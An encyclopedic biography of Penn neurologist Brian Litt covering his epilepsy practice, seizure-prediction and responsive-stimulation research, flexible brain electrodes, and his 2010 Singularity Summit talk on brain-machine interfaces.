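# Brian Litt: neurologist, epilepsy specialist and neuroengineer at the University of Pennsylvania

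## Training, clinical practice and posts at Penn

Brian Litt is an American neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia. He treats people with epilepsy and runs a laboratory that builds devices to record from the brain and act on it. The laboratory's field is neuroengineering, the use of engineering methods to measure, model and treat the nervous system. Litt holds professorships in medicine and engineering. In 2010 he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on AI and future technology.

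### Epilepsy and how doctors record it

Epilepsy is a lasting tendency to have seizures. During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire together when they should not, usually for a minute or two. The effect depends on which cells are involved, and can be an odd smell, a blank stare, a twitching hand, or a convulsion with loss of consciousness. Doctors try drugs first, and these are enough for most people. Magubane, of Penn, writes in *Novel Tools for the Treatment and Diagnosis of Epilepsy* that about 30% of patients continue to have seizures. In a 2016 federal grant abstract, included in Neurotree's collection of Litt's grants, *Evolution of Seizure Precursors in Refactory Epilepsy*, Litt and the computational neuroscientist Danielle Bassett wrote that 65 million people worldwide have epilepsy and that over 20 million of them have seizures despite maximal drug treatment.

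For many of those 20 million people, the remaining hope is an operation. A surgeon can remove the patch of brain where the seizures begin, destroy it with a laser, or implant a device that stimulates it, but doctors have to find the patch first.

Doctors find where seizures start largely by using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Ordinary EEG uses electrodes on the scalp. It is painless, but the skull weakens and smears the signal, and activity deep in the brain may not show up. When scalp recordings and scans leave the source in doubt, a surgeon can place electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside it, a method called intracranial EEG. The patient then stays in hospital for days or weeks, often on reduced medication, while staff wait for seizures and note where each one starts. Even then, the source can be unclear. Litt and Bassett wrote that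 clinicians often disagree about when and where a seizure began, and that nobody could test a proposed operation except by performing it.

The simplest stimulators deliver pulses on a schedule, while a closed-loop device responds to brain activity. Its electrodes send intracranial EEG to a small implanted computer, where an algorithm checks for patterns associated with seizures. When it finds one, the device sends a pulse to the tissue. Detecting a seizure that has already begun is much easier than predicting one and giving warning before it starts. Magubane describes an implant by the company NeuroPace, for which Litt licensed algorithms, as the first closed-loop stimulator for epilepsy.

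### From Harvard to Philadelphia

Litt received an AB in engineering and applied sciences from Harvard in 1982 and an MD from Johns Hopkins in 1986, according to *Brian Litt, MD*, his Penn Medicine faculty page. He stayed at Hopkins for the rest of his training, starting with a year's internship in internal medicine. He then held a Dana Foundation fellowship at the university's Applied Physics Laboratory, where he worked on magnetoencephalography, which measures the faint magnetic fields that the brain's currents produce outside the head. Next he completed a neurology residency, serving as chief resident in his last year, and a fellowship in epilepsy and clinical neurophysiology from 1991 to 1993. He earned his board certificate in neurology in 1992 and two more in clinical neurophysiology in 1996.

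Sources disagree by a year on when Litt's residency began. An old CV, Litt Lab's *Brian Litt*, dates the Dana fellowship to 1988 to 1989 and the residency to 1989 to 1991. Penn Medicine and the physicians' directory Doximity date the residency to 1988 to 1991. The longer residency is probably right, because neurology training in the United States normally takes three years after the internship and the old CV lists nothing for 1987 to 1988.

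Litt's first faculty post, from 1993 to 1996, was in neurology at Hopkins and Sinai Hospital of Baltimore. From 1996 to 1999 he worked in Atlanta, in neurology at Emory University and bioengineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology. This was the first time he held medical and engineering posts simultaneously, and he has done so ever since.

Litt probably arrived at Penn in 1999, although Magubane gives the date as 2002. Litt Lab's CV ends his Atlanta posts in 1999, and Doximity lists a Georgia medical licence from 1996 to 1999 and a Pennsylvania licence from 1999. Neither record states when he started at Penn, but if 2002 were correct, he would have spent three years with a Pennsylvania licence and no known job.

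The heading of the American Neurological Association's 2024 speaker biography, *Brian Litt, MD, PhD, FANA*, includes a PhD. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the text below it gives only "M.D.", and neither Penn Medicine nor Litt Lab lists a doctorate besides the medical one.

### Patients and recordings

Litt is Perelman Professor of Neurology and a professor of neurosurgery at Penn's Perelman School of Medicine, and a professor of bioengineering at the university's School of Engineering and Applied Science. He can therefore look after a patient with electrodes in the brain and also supervise the engineering student who analyses the signals. According to *Brian Litt, MD*, Penn Medicine's profile for prospective patients, he still sees patients aged 16 and over and has privileges at three of the university's hospitals.

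*Director of the Penn Epilepsy Center* (2021), a University of Pennsylvania job advertisement, describes the centre's clinical work. Its epileptologists (neurologists who specialise in epilepsy) read EEGs, including intracranial ones, and decide who should have surgery. They map which parts of the brain a patient needs for speech or movement, so that the surgeon can spare those areas, and they manage implanted stimulators.

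Litt's applications for equipment show how this work supplies his laboratory with data. In 2011 he asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a 256-channel recording system with 48 terabytes of storage. The medical school would care for the patients, who needed electrodes anyway for their surgical evaluation, and the engineering school would provide the expertise to collect, store and analyse the data. In the abstract, which Neurotree reproduces, he wrote that the group had until then relied mainly on recordings from other institutions, such as the Mayo Clinic and Thomas Jefferson University Hospital. Ten years later he applied for a 512-channel system because 256 channels had become the limit. Besides epilepsy, the group used the recordings to study memory, hearing and movement disorders, since electrodes inside the skull let researchers observe the working human brain in ways that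 are rarely possible otherwise.

Some of Litt's research questions also come from clinical work. Doctors in monitoring units often taper a patient's drugs to bring on seizures, and in 2025 Litt and colleagues reported that tapering does not change the rate of "spikes", the brief abnormal discharges between seizures. Another 2025 paper is about whether doctors could use electrical stimulation to provoke the seizures they need to see. Doing so might spare patients some of the waiting. Litt's 2016 project with Bassett began with the disagreements among clinicians over intracranial EEG. He and Bassett proposed to model each patient's seizure network on a computer, simulate operations on it, and compare the predicted results with the actual ones.

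Litt also directed the Penn Epilepsy Center for years but no longer does. The American Neurological Association's 2024 biography called him the center's past director, though a Penn Medicine faculty page last updated in October 2025 still listed him as director. That page seems to combine a recent list of papers with an old list of titles. Penn advertised for a new director in July 2021, and Penn Medicine's *Kathryn Adamiak Davis, MD, MTR* now lists Davis, an epileptologist and chief of the epilepsy division, in the post. A notice printed below Magubane's article still listed Litt as director when he won an award in 2022, so the handover came between then and the 2024 biography.

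### The Center for Neuroengineering and Therapeutics

Litt still directs the Center for Neuroengineering and Therapeutics (CNT), which brings together his laboratory and several others. He can fairly be called a founder of the center, though he shares the credit. CNT called him its founder in December 2015, when he won a research prize, and called Davis a co-founder in a 2019 *News & Events* item.

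The evidence narrows the CNT's founding year only to somewhere from 2012 to 2014. The Penn Department of Neurology's undated *Translational Centers of Excellence* has the CNT beginning "4.5 years ago". Other parts of that text mention events of 2020, but the paragraph about the CNT must be older, because counting back from 2020 gives 2015 or 2016, and the CNT was already announcing a research retreat in February 2015. The paragraph describes a later Penn venture, which opened in 2017, as just emerging, and counting back from that year gives about 2012 or 2013. Litt still called the CNT "new" in the abstract of a grant that began in July 2015.

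Its purpose was to get the medical and engineering schools working on the same problems, above all on devices that restore functions of the brain and nervous system which disease or disability has taken away. The neurology department's list of major faculty gives an idea of the range:

- Davis uses brain imaging and intracranial recordings to locate the source of seizures.
- Flavia Vitale makes electrodes and wearable sensors from new materials.
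- Timothy Lucas, a neurosurgeon, ran a laboratory for neuromodulation, which means changing the activity of nerve cells with a device.
- Kacy Cullen has worked on growing replacement connections for the brain.

Davis, Vitale and Lucas have each been co-director, and Davis is now associate director. Bassett was a member too. The CNT also employs data specialists, whose skills have been useful outside neurology. In 2023 its director of neuroinformatics, Joost Wagenaar, was leading the data work for Penn's new Center for Immune Health.

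The 2017 venture was the Penn Center for Health, Devices and Technology, or Penn Health-Tech, which grew out of the CNT's programmes and staff. It added business to medicine and engineering, and it helps people at Penn and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia turn ideas for medical devices into products, partly through pilot grants. Penn Health-Tech's *Brian Litt, MD* lists Litt as faculty director, while Penn Medicine lists him as co-director. By Penn Health-Tech's count, he had 17 patents and over 130 papers, and had co-founded three companies.

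### Honours and trainees

In 2013 the Brain Research Foundation gave Litt a two-year, $150,000 grant to develop nanodevices that would deliver drugs, genes or electrical stimulation directly to the affected brain cells without acting on the rest of the body. The foundation reserves these grants for projects so new that other funders may not yet consider them. The award is evidence that reviewers found the proposal promising, but not that the devices worked. In the same year Penn gave him its Luigi Mastroianni Clinical Innovator Award, listed in Penn Medicine's *Faculty & Staff Awards*.

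In December 2015 Litt received the American Epilepsy Society's Research Recognition Award for Clinical Science, which recognized past work and came with $10,000. Penn Almanac's *Brian Litt* connects the award with his research on hardware, machine learning and fast computing for implantable devices, and with his record of turning laboratory science into tools for diagnosis and treatment. He won the NIH Director's Pioneer Award in 2020 for a project on implants that converse with patients, and gave the American Neurological Association's F.E. Bennett Memorial Lecture in 2024.

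Litt's 2022 Landis Award, for mentoring, came from the National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), the part of the NIH that funds most of this research. Sas explains in a Penn notice that the $100,000 supplemented a grant Litt already held, and that he was to spend it on the careers of additional trainees. Under the rules NINDS published for the previous year's round, a scientist was considered only if at least two current or former trainees had sent nominations detailing how the scientist had influenced their decisions. The award is therefore better evidence about Litt as a teacher than the trainee totals in his biographies, though these are large, at over 50 graduate students and postdoctoral fellows in Penn Health-Tech's older text and over 85 in the American Neurological Association's from 2024.

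Much of this teaching went through a programme that Litt set up with NIH money in 2015. In the grant abstract, which Grantome reproduces, he argued that new devices were slow to reach patients because there were too few "talented engineers educated in clinical science" and physicians with technical skill. The programme therefore trained the two groups together. Engineering PhD students spent an extended period in the clinic with a mentor, and physicians who had finished their medical degrees spent time immersed in an engineering laboratory. Both groups also learned about device regulation and practical skills such as writing grants and managing a laboratory. NIH's *Training Program in Neuroengineering and Medicine* lists a renewal in 2020, worth $437,226 that year, and a project period that ran to June 2025.

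Preya Shah and Nicolette Driscoll, who both earned their doctorates at the CNT, won the bioengineering department's Sol Pollack award for the best thesis, in 2019 and 2021 respectively. Litt supervised Driscoll's work jointly with Vitale, a younger faculty member whose promotion to assistant professor the CNT had announced in 2018. Three more CNT students won National Science Foundation fellowships in 2023.

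In "Engineering the Next Generation of Brain Scientists", a 2015 article in *Neuron*, Litt argued that engineering supplied so many of the tools of brain research that neuroscience students could no longer treat it as outside their field. According to a summary by the Center for Neuroengineering and Therapeutics, he recommended teaching across disciplines, open-source resources, hands-on learning and core requirements in technology.

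## Predicting seizures and building better electrodes

In a closed-loop device for epilepsy, electrodes record brain activity, and software reduces the signal to a few numbers, called features, such as its strength or how jagged it is. A classifier, a program fitted to earlier recordings, uses these features to detect a seizure or predict that one is likely soon. The device then sends an electrical pulse, though some devices light a warning lamp instead.

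Litt has worked on all of these parts, with different people for each. He developed the early features and classifiers with the engineers George Vachtsevanos, Rosana Esteller and Javier Echauz, in a collaboration that began during his years in Atlanta. He developed the electrodes mostly with John Rogers, a materials scientist then at the University of Illinois, and Jonathan Viventi, who was Litt's doctoral student. He made and studied very long recordings with Gregory Worrell of the Mayo Clinic.

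### Energy before a seizure

In *Epileptic Seizures May Begin Hours in Advance of Clinical Onset*, Litt, Esteller and colleagues (2001) argued that seizures build up over hours. Neurologists had thought for decades that a seizure began only a few seconds before its symptoms. The five patients in the study had mesial temporal lobe epilepsy, in which seizures start in or near the hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in and over both temporal lobes to find where the seizures started, and the recordings ran for 3 to 14 days. The team studied the first five eligible patients admitted, rather than choosing patients in whom the method worked.

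The main feature was energy, which is very cheap to compute. The software squared the voltage $x[n]$ at each sample, 200 times a second, and averaged the squares over windows of 250 samples:

$$E_k = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{n=1}^{250} x[n]^2$$

It then kept a running total, the accumulated energy, adding the mean of ten successive windows at each step:

$$A_m = A_{m-1} + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} E_k$$

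Squares are never negative, so this total always climbs. What matters is how steeply.

In three of the patients, long bursts of high energy, some lasting over half an hour, became more common from about seven hours before a seizure. One of the three also had 37 tiny seizures, too local to cause symptoms, most of them within two hours of one of her six full seizures. Accumulated energy was the only measure the team tested in all five patients. They compared 30 recordings of the run-up to a seizure with 50 hour-long recordings from other times. A simple threshold correctly identified 27 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 6 of the 50. On average, accumulated energy crossed the threshold 18.5 minutes before the seizure, though in one patient the average was only 1.3 minutes.

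These are good results, but they came from favourable conditions. The researchers knew when every seizure had happened, and they chose the threshold using the same recordings they tested it on. They left out 14 pre-seizure periods because the surrounding data had gaps or interference. Normal sleep also raises the energy, so they had to compare sleep recordings with other sleep recordings. Doctors were also reducing the patients' medication at the time. Litt and colleagues said this was not yet real prediction, which would mean running the method forward in time without knowing when the next seizure was due. They also disclosed that Litt, Esteller, Echauz and Vachtsevanos had founded a small company, IntelliMedix, which supported the research.

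A year later, Litt and Echauz reviewed the field in *Prediction of epileptic seizures* (2002). Some groups had borrowed from chaos theory, treating the EEG as a path through space, and found that the path seemed to grow more regular before a seizure. Others had trained neural networks. Litt and Echauz concluded that there was strong evidence that temporal lobe seizures could be predicted at least 20 minutes ahead. They also wrote that no journal had yet published a controlled, prospective study, so calling the evidence "strong" now looks overconfident.

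Their view of devices has held up better. They expected the first implants to detect seizures that had already begun, and later ones to act earlier and earlier. A gentle treatment might be enough if given long before a seizure. If it had few side effects, patients could tolerate more false alarms, because a needless pulse they cannot feel does very little harm, while a false warning light may stop them from driving to work.

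### What a predictor has to beat

Accumulated energy predicted seizures poorly when researchers tested it on other people. In recordings from 21 patients, a forward-running version caught only 18 to 31% of seizures. Esteller, Litt and others from the original team similarly concluded in *Continuous energy variation during the seizure cycle* (2005) that energy alone was not sufficient and that a working predictor would have to combine several features. D'Alessandro (2005), another member of the team, combined several features using a neural network. The method worked in one patient and failed in another.

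The larger problem was statistical. *Seizure prediction*, a 2018 review by Kuhlmann, Lehnertz and colleagues, describes an influential 2007 survey that found researchers had used flawed methods to show that their algorithms beat chance. With better tests, the apparent success disappeared. The survey concluded that nobody could yet say whether seizures were predictable.

The share of seizures that a warning system catches, called its sensitivity, can't be interpreted without knowing how much of the time the warning was on. If a warning light is on at random 30% of the time and a patient has 20 seizures, about 6 of them will happen while the light is on, purely by chance. If the light is on 90% of the time, that number rises to about 18.

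To claim more than luck, a predictor has to beat 6 by a clear margin. *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* gives the formula for the probability that a random light, on for a fraction $\rho$ of the time, catches at least $n$ of $N$ seizures:

$$p = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{k}\rho^k(1-\rho)^{N-k}$$

With $N=20$ and $\rho=0.3$, luck alone produces 6 or more hits 58% of the time and 9 or more 11% of the time. The probability drops just below the customary 5% at 10 hits, so a device that catches 9 of 20 seizures does not pass. This test cannot be applied to the 2001 result, because 80 selected recordings are not enough to work out how much of an ordinary week the light would have been on.

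Even this test is too easy in some cases. If a patient's seizures mostly come in the morning, a light that goes on every morning will beat a random one without using any EEG. That might still help the patient, but it wouldn't show that the brain gives a signal before a seizure. Kuhlmann and colleagues recommend adjusting the random predictor for time of day, or shuffling the seizure times and checking whether the algorithm does as well on the shuffled times as on the real ones.

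Seizures that come in clusters cause a similar problem, since one seizure is a fairly good predictor of the next. *Forecasting Seizures in Dogs with Naturally Occurring Epilepsy* (Howbert, Patterson and colleagues, including Litt and Worrell, 2014) addressed this using 978 days of intracranial EEG from three dogs, with 125 seizures. The algorithm measured the signal's power in six frequency bands on each of 16 channels and gave 90-minute warnings, which counted only if they began at least five minutes before a seizure. In all three dogs, it beat a random predictor that spent the same amount of time in warning. When the researchers counted only seizures that came at least four hours after the last one, 53 remained, and the algorithm still beat chance in two dogs. In one of those two, with warnings active about 30% of the time, it caught 89% of all seizures but only 56% of the isolated ones.

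The dog study was part of a wider move towards long recordings that anybody could use. Litt's group and the Mayo Clinic put the data on a shared website, ieeg.org, and Litt later co-founded Blackfynn, a Philadelphia company that managed data for neurological research. Shared data also made seizure-prediction contests possible. Two early ones, in 2007 and 2009, drew fewer than ten entrants, and none did better than chance. Litt co-wrote the report on a 2014 contest that used recordings from people and dogs. The winning algorithm scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and its score fell by about 8% on a much larger dataset. Kuhlmann and colleagues note, however, that some entries in a large contest will do well by luck, and that old recordings can only indicate which algorithms are worth testing in a real trial.

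### The NeuroVista trial

By then, the real trial had taken place in Melbourne. In *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system*, Cook, O'Brien and colleagues (2013) tested a device made by NeuroVista, a Seattle company, in 15 people whose drugs had not controlled their seizures. Wires ran under the skin from 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain to a transmitter in the chest, which sent the EEG to a hand-held box. The box showed a red light when the risk of a seizure was high, a white light when it was moderate and a blue light when it was low.

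DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, explain how the company built the algorithm. Its engineers collected hospital recordings from over 200 patients and tried more than 5,000 ways of extracting a feature. They settled on 288 features from 16 channels, six filters and three kinds of analysis, and a training program chose the best 16 for each patient. Patients could use the red light only if it caught more than 65% of seizures and outperformed a random light. Of the 14 people who finished the recording phase, 11 had an algorithm that passed.

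Accounts differ on how many of the 11 patients could be scored after four months of using the lights. Kuhlmann and colleagues give results for nine, and the warnings beat chance in all of them:

| Patients | Seizures caught under red light | Time under red light |
|---|---|---|
| One, with 13 seizures | 86% | 27% |
| One, with 3 seizures | 100% | 31% |
| One, with 3 seizures | 100% | 3% |
| The other six | 54–71% | 15–41% |

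The two perfect scores are not equally impressive. A random light that is on 31% of the time will catch three seizures out of three about 3% of the time, which is not very rare when nine people are in the study. At 3% of the time, the odds are about 1 in 37,000. The patient with 13 seizures is as convincing, at roughly 1 in 40,000, despite the lower sensitivity. (These sums treat the seizures as independent of each other, which is generous.)

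The blue light may have been more useful. It worked well enough to switch on in only five patients. Four of them had no seizures while it was lit, and the fifth had very few. The red light gave an average warning of 114 minutes, ranging from 5 minutes to 16 hours. The average leaves enough time to take a pill, but the timing varies too much for a patient to plan an afternoon around it. DiLorenzo and colleagues also report that many patients' algorithms needed retraining about every four months.

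The trial was too small to show whether the patients benefited. Cook's team found no significant change in anxiety, depression, seizure severity or quality of life four months after implantation, and patients had four serious device-related problems within the first year, including an infection. An unplanned finding was that seizure diaries are very unreliable. Patients logged anywhere from 6% of the number of seizures the device recorded to over 13 times that number, which is a problem for drug trials that depend on diaries.

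Litt was not an author of the Melbourne paper, but he had ties to NeuroVista. In the dog study, which used the same implant, he disclosed that he had been a paid consultant to the company, had received research money from it, and held patents on forecasting devices. The consultancy NAMSA calls him a co-founder of NeuroVista in a biography, but this is probably wrong. Penn Health-Tech lists NeuroVista only among the companies to which he contributed technology, and a founder would normally have said so in such a detailed disclosure. The company ran out of money after the trial, and patients lost their devices. In 2023 Jessica Hamzelou of *MIT Technology Review* reported that one woman had fought to keep hers.

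### Forecasts in days instead of minutes

The most important discovery since then has been that seizures follow slow cycles. Neurology Reviews' *How seizure prediction may benefit patients with epilepsy* (2019) describes an analysis by Maxime Baud and others of people who had a brain stimulator for up to ten years. Abnormal activity between seizures rose and fell daily and also over several days or weeks, most often 20 to 30 days, though the length of the cycle differed from person to person. Hospital stays last only a week or two, which is too short to show the longer cycles.

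Cycles make it possible to forecast tomorrow's seizure risk, instead of sounding an alarm for the next half hour. In 2021 Timothée Proix, Baud and others tested such forecasts on stimulator data from 157 people. Forecasts for the next day beat chance in 66% of the people, and forecasts three days ahead did so in 39%. In *Seizure forecasting*, Baud, Proix and colleagues credit long-term EEG devices and the discovery of cycles with speeding up a field that had been small and slow.

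As of 2026 there is probably no approved device that forecasts seizures as NeuroVista's did. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Minder, an implant that records EEG continuously from under the scalp, made by a Melbourne company that Cook helped to found. It can be implanted without opening the skull, but it doesn't forecast seizures. Nobody has yet run the large trial needed to learn whether forecasts make patients safer.

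### NeuroPace and responsive stimulation

NeuroPace, a California company, took on the problem of detecting seizures, which is easier than predicting them. By 2002 it had licensed patents from Penn, Georgia Tech and Emory that named Litt as an inventor, and Echauz had gone to work there. In their review that year, Litt and Echauz disclosed that Litt had received stock options worth less than 0.25% of the company.

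The company's RNS System sits in an opening in the skull, with up to two leads running to the places where the seizures start. Each lead has four electrodes. One of its detection features is line length, which Esteller, Echauz, Litt and two others described in 2001. It is the sum of the jumps between neighbouring samples:

$$L=\sum_{n}\bigl|x[n]-x[n-1]\bigr|$$

A signal's line gets longer when the signal becomes larger or faster, and during a seizure it usually does both. The sum needs no multiplication, so a small battery can power the calculation for years. The device compares recent line length with a longer stretch of background, and when the difference passes a limit set by the doctor, it sends a short burst of pulses. In many patients this happens hundreds of times a day, mostly in response to activity that would never have become a seizure. These false alarms are acceptable because,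 as Litt and Echauz explained, patients generally do not feel the pulses.

The FDA approved the system in 2013, after a trial in which 191 people had the implant but only half had the stimulation turned on at first. Seizures fell by 38% in the stimulated group and by 17% in the unstimulated group. After nine years the median reduction was 75%, though by then there was no comparison group, and people whose implants did not help were more likely to have dropped out. Few patients become permanently seizure-free, but the system has probably helped more people than any other work Litt contributed to.

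### Electrodes that fit the brain

Predicting seizures depends on what the electrodes can pick up. The usual surface grid is a silicone sheet with metal discs about a centimetre apart, each with its own wire. A seizure can start in an area much smaller than the gap between two discs, but a finer grid would soon need more wires than a surgeon could bring out through the skull. The sheet is also too stiff to follow the folds of the brain.

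Dae-Hyeong Kim, Viventi, Litt, Rogers and others addressed the stiffness in *Dissolvable films of silk fibroin for ultrathin conformal bio-integrated electronics* (2010). An electrode sheet thin enough to fit the brain's surface is too floppy to handle, so they mounted it on a film of silk protein, which David Kaplan and Fiorenzo Omenetto's group at Tufts University knew how to make. The silk dissolves on the wet brain, and surface tension pulls the electronics into the grooves. The team tested 30-electrode arrays on the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. A sheet 76 micrometres thick made poor contact, one of 2.5 micrometres did better, and a mesh of the same thickness, with the material between the electrodes cut away, gave the best signals.

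Viventi and colleagues, again including Litt and Rogers, worked on the wiring in *Flexible, foldable, actively multiplexed, high-density electrode array for mapping brain activity in vivo* (2011). Their array had 360 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, on a patch about a centimetre across. Each electrode had two silicon transistors beside it, one to amplify the signal and one to act as a switch. The electronics turn on one row at a time, read all of its columns together, then move to the next, many times a second. The number of wires therefore grows with the sum of the rows and columns rather than their product, and 39 wires were enough for all 360 electrodes.

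The researchers laid the array on a cat's brain and used a drug to provoke seizures. An ordinary grid would have fitted about one electrode disc on the same patch. The new array recorded waves travelling across the patch, and some curled into spirals that kept turning, much as electrical waves do in a heart that has lost its rhythm. If human seizures behave the same way, a stimulator might stop one by breaking up the spiral, which would take far less current than quieting the whole region. Drug-induced seizures in an anaesthetised cat are only weak evidence that this would work in people.

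Litt also co-founded MC10, a company built on Rogers's stretchable electronics, but its best-known products were sensors worn on the skin. According to Magubane, the charity CURE Epilepsy funded more of Litt's work on flexible implants after he pointed out in 2011 that the wires in existing devices did not conform to the brain. Viventi now has his own laboratory at Duke University. In 2020, he and Rogers published a successor with 1,008 electrodes. They tested it in monkeys, and smaller versions lasted more than a year in rats.

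Neither the silk mesh nor the array with built-in switches has become a standard tool in hospitals. The switches need power, and current can leak into the brain if body fluid gets through the coating, so a long-lasting seal has been one of the hardest parts to make. Simpler thin films have reached hospitals sooner. In 2025 the FDA cleared one from another company, Precision Neuroscience, to be implanted for up to 30 days. It has 1,024 electrodes, with no transistors among them.

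## The 2010 Singularity Summit talk

In August 2010, four months after the paper on silk-mounted electrodes, Litt gave a talk called "The past, present and future of brain machine interfaces" at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. A brain-machine interface, also called a brain-computer interface, carries signals between the brain and a machine, in one direction or both. The epilepsy stimulators Litt had worked on fit this definition, though most people use the term for devices that let a paralysed person move a cursor or a robotic arm.

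### The Summit and its theme

The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the future of AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosted the summit. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded the conference in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. It regularly drew over 800 people and featured about 25 speakers over two days. The 2010 meeting took place on 14 and 15 August at the Hyatt Regency.

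The "singularity" in the name comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 he argued that human history would become unpredictable once something on Earth was much more intelligent than people are. He thought this might be an AI, but it might also be a person whose brain had been improved or who was closely connected to a computer. He called improving human intelligence in these ways intelligence amplification. The process could reinforce itself, since cleverer people would build better tools for making people cleverer. The organisers' press release of 2 June, which the ethicist Andy Miah reposted as *The Singularity Summit* (2010), calls this feedback "closing the loop", a phrase that has little to do with Litt's closed-loop devices.

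The theme for 2010 was intelligence amplification. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, called it "the other route to the Singularity" in the press release and announced a shift towards neuroscience, bioscience and cognitive enhancement. The programme therefore had more biologists and physicians than one might expect from an AI organisation. Ellen Heber-Katz studied mice that regrow tissue, Lance Becker, an emergency physician, worked on resuscitation, and Terry Sejnowski and Dennis Bray debated whether anyone could soon emulate a living brain. The AI researchers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind the same year.

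Many of the organisers were transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. World Transformed's biography of Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, describes the Summit as the largest conference on "transhumanist technologies". The speakers were more mixed, and included James Randi, a magician known for debunking psychics, and Irene Pepperberg, who studied the intelligence of parrots. One reader of the LessWrong post announcing the event, *Singularity Summit 2010 on Aug. 14-15 in San Francisco* (2010), doubted that either of them believed in a coming singularity, and added that many attendees did not think it was imminent. Speaking at the Summit is therefore poor evidence of what a person believed.

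### How Litt came to speak

Neither Litt nor the organisers seem to have published an account of his invitation, but the announcements narrow down when he joined the programme. The press release of 2 June does not mention him. *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010), a blog post of 24 June, also omits him from its list of 13 speakers, but that list was only a sample. By August, We Blog the World (2010) listed "Dr. Litt" among the first day's speakers, along with Hassabis, Sejnowski, Bray and the touch researcher Mandayam Srinivasan.

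The lists of topics suggest a narrower window, with Litt and Srinivasan probably joining between early June and 21 July. The June release mentions brain-computer interfacing, but not neuroengineering (Litt's field) or haptics, the technology of touch (Srinivasan's field). Both appear in *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010), a listing that Michael Anissimov, the institute's media director, posted on 21 July.

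They may have replaced Alan Snyder, who used magnetic pulses to try to improve narrow mental skills, and Joe Tsien, who had bred mice with better memories. The June announcements listed both men, but MIRI lists no recording of either. That doesn't prove that they dropped out, since MIRI also lists no recording of Anita Goel, a physicist and physician who was still on the programme in August.

Litt was an obvious choice in any case. He worked on implants, which the press release mentions in its first sentence, and his electrodes had just been in the news. In April, Wired's *Ultrathin Silk-Based Electronics Make Better Brain Implants* (2010) presented the silk films as a way to improve brain-computer interfaces for paralysed people and quoted Litt as saying the work "heralds a new class of implantable devices". Ten days before the Summit, Litt published a paper with Worrell and others at the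 Mayo Clinic on "microseizures", seizure-like bursts so local that ordinary clinical electrodes miss them but a very fine electrode picks them up.

There may also have been a personal connection. Like Litt, Becker was then at Penn, and Heber-Katz worked at the Wistar Institute, on Penn's campus. Three of about twenty speakers at the San Francisco conference therefore came from the same few blocks of Philadelphia, though this may be a coincidence.

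Another neuroengineer, Ed Boyden of MIT, had spoken at the 2009 Summit about using light to control brain cells and augment brain function. The New Atlantis (2009) found his subject more practical and closer to the present than the rest of that programme.

The Summit is Litt's only known appearance at a futurist or transhumanist event. The other lectures listed in a 2010 University of Pennsylvania biographical sketch were for colleagues, such as symposium talks at the American Epilepsy Society in 2004 and the American Neurological Association in 2006.

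### What Litt said

MIRI lists an audio recording of the talk but no transcript. The LessWrong post *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* links to twelve videos from the meeting, but not Litt's. Next Big Future, a technology blog, prints an unattributed passage that reads like the talk's abstract, followed by the blogger's own notes. Speakers usually write their own abstracts, so this passage is probably the best evidence of Litt's views. Singularity Hub, a news site, has another listener's account, and a third account comes from an attendee's slides. Singularity Hub wrongly calls Litt a surgeon (Penn Medicine lists him as an attending neurologist), which is a reason to be careful with any detail that appears only there.

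In what appears to be the talk's abstract, Litt classifies brain-machine interfaces and describes their medical uses and the technical and scientific problems that hold them back. He expects devices that restore lost functions to lead to devices that augment healthy people, and he calls for ethical care in that transition.

Engineers commonly classify neural interfaces by the direction signals travel. In 2010, devices that send signals into the nervous system were the most mature. Roughly 200,000 people had a cochlear implant, which turns sound into pulses on the hearing nerve. Devices that read signals out of the nervous system were still experimental. In 2006, the BrainGate team, led by Leigh Hochberg and John Donoghue, had reported that a paralysed man could move a cursor using 96 electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Few devices did both, and the most advanced of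 them, NeuroPace's epilepsy stimulator, was still three years from approval.

Some of the obstacles were engineering problems. Litt's arrays were meant to address stiffness and wiring, but the body also forms scar tissue around an electrode, and the signal may fade over months or years. An implant must also run for years without heating nearby tissue.

The scientific obstacle is harder to overcome through engineering. A cochlear implant works because the inner ear has a simple layout, with high notes at one end and low notes at the other, so engineers know which electrode to use for each sound. Nobody has found a comparable layout for memories or ideas. Without one, better electrodes would give researchers clearer recordings that they still could not interpret.

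This makes the strangest remarks attributed to Litt hard to judge. According to listeners' notes, he talked about archiving a personality and storing ideas. It is unclear whether he meant these as predictions or distant possibilities, or said them to suit the audience. They would not have stood out at this conference. The press release says Sejnowski believed people were "just ten years away" from being able to upload themselves to a computer, which nobody has done in the sixteen years since.

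None of the accounts records Litt's views on AI risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* (2010) quotes Vassar, one of his hosts, as saying that either robots would kill everyone or people would live forever, but nothing connects Litt with that opinion.

### Fifty bits a minute

The data rate reported from the talk, 50 bits a minute or about 0.8 bits a second, can be compared with later results. It was presumably the rate for a person using an interface to communicate.

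Researchers at the time usually worked out such rates from how often a user made a choice and how often the choice was right. If there are $N$ options and the user gets the intended one with probability $P$, each choice conveys

$$B=\log_2 N+P\log_2 P+(1-P)\log_2\frac{1-P}{N-1}$$

bits. With 36 letters and digits on a screen and 90% accuracy, that is about 4.2 bits. Fifty bits a minute is then about 12 choices a minute, one of them wrong. Once the user has gone back to fix the mistake, this is around two words a minute.

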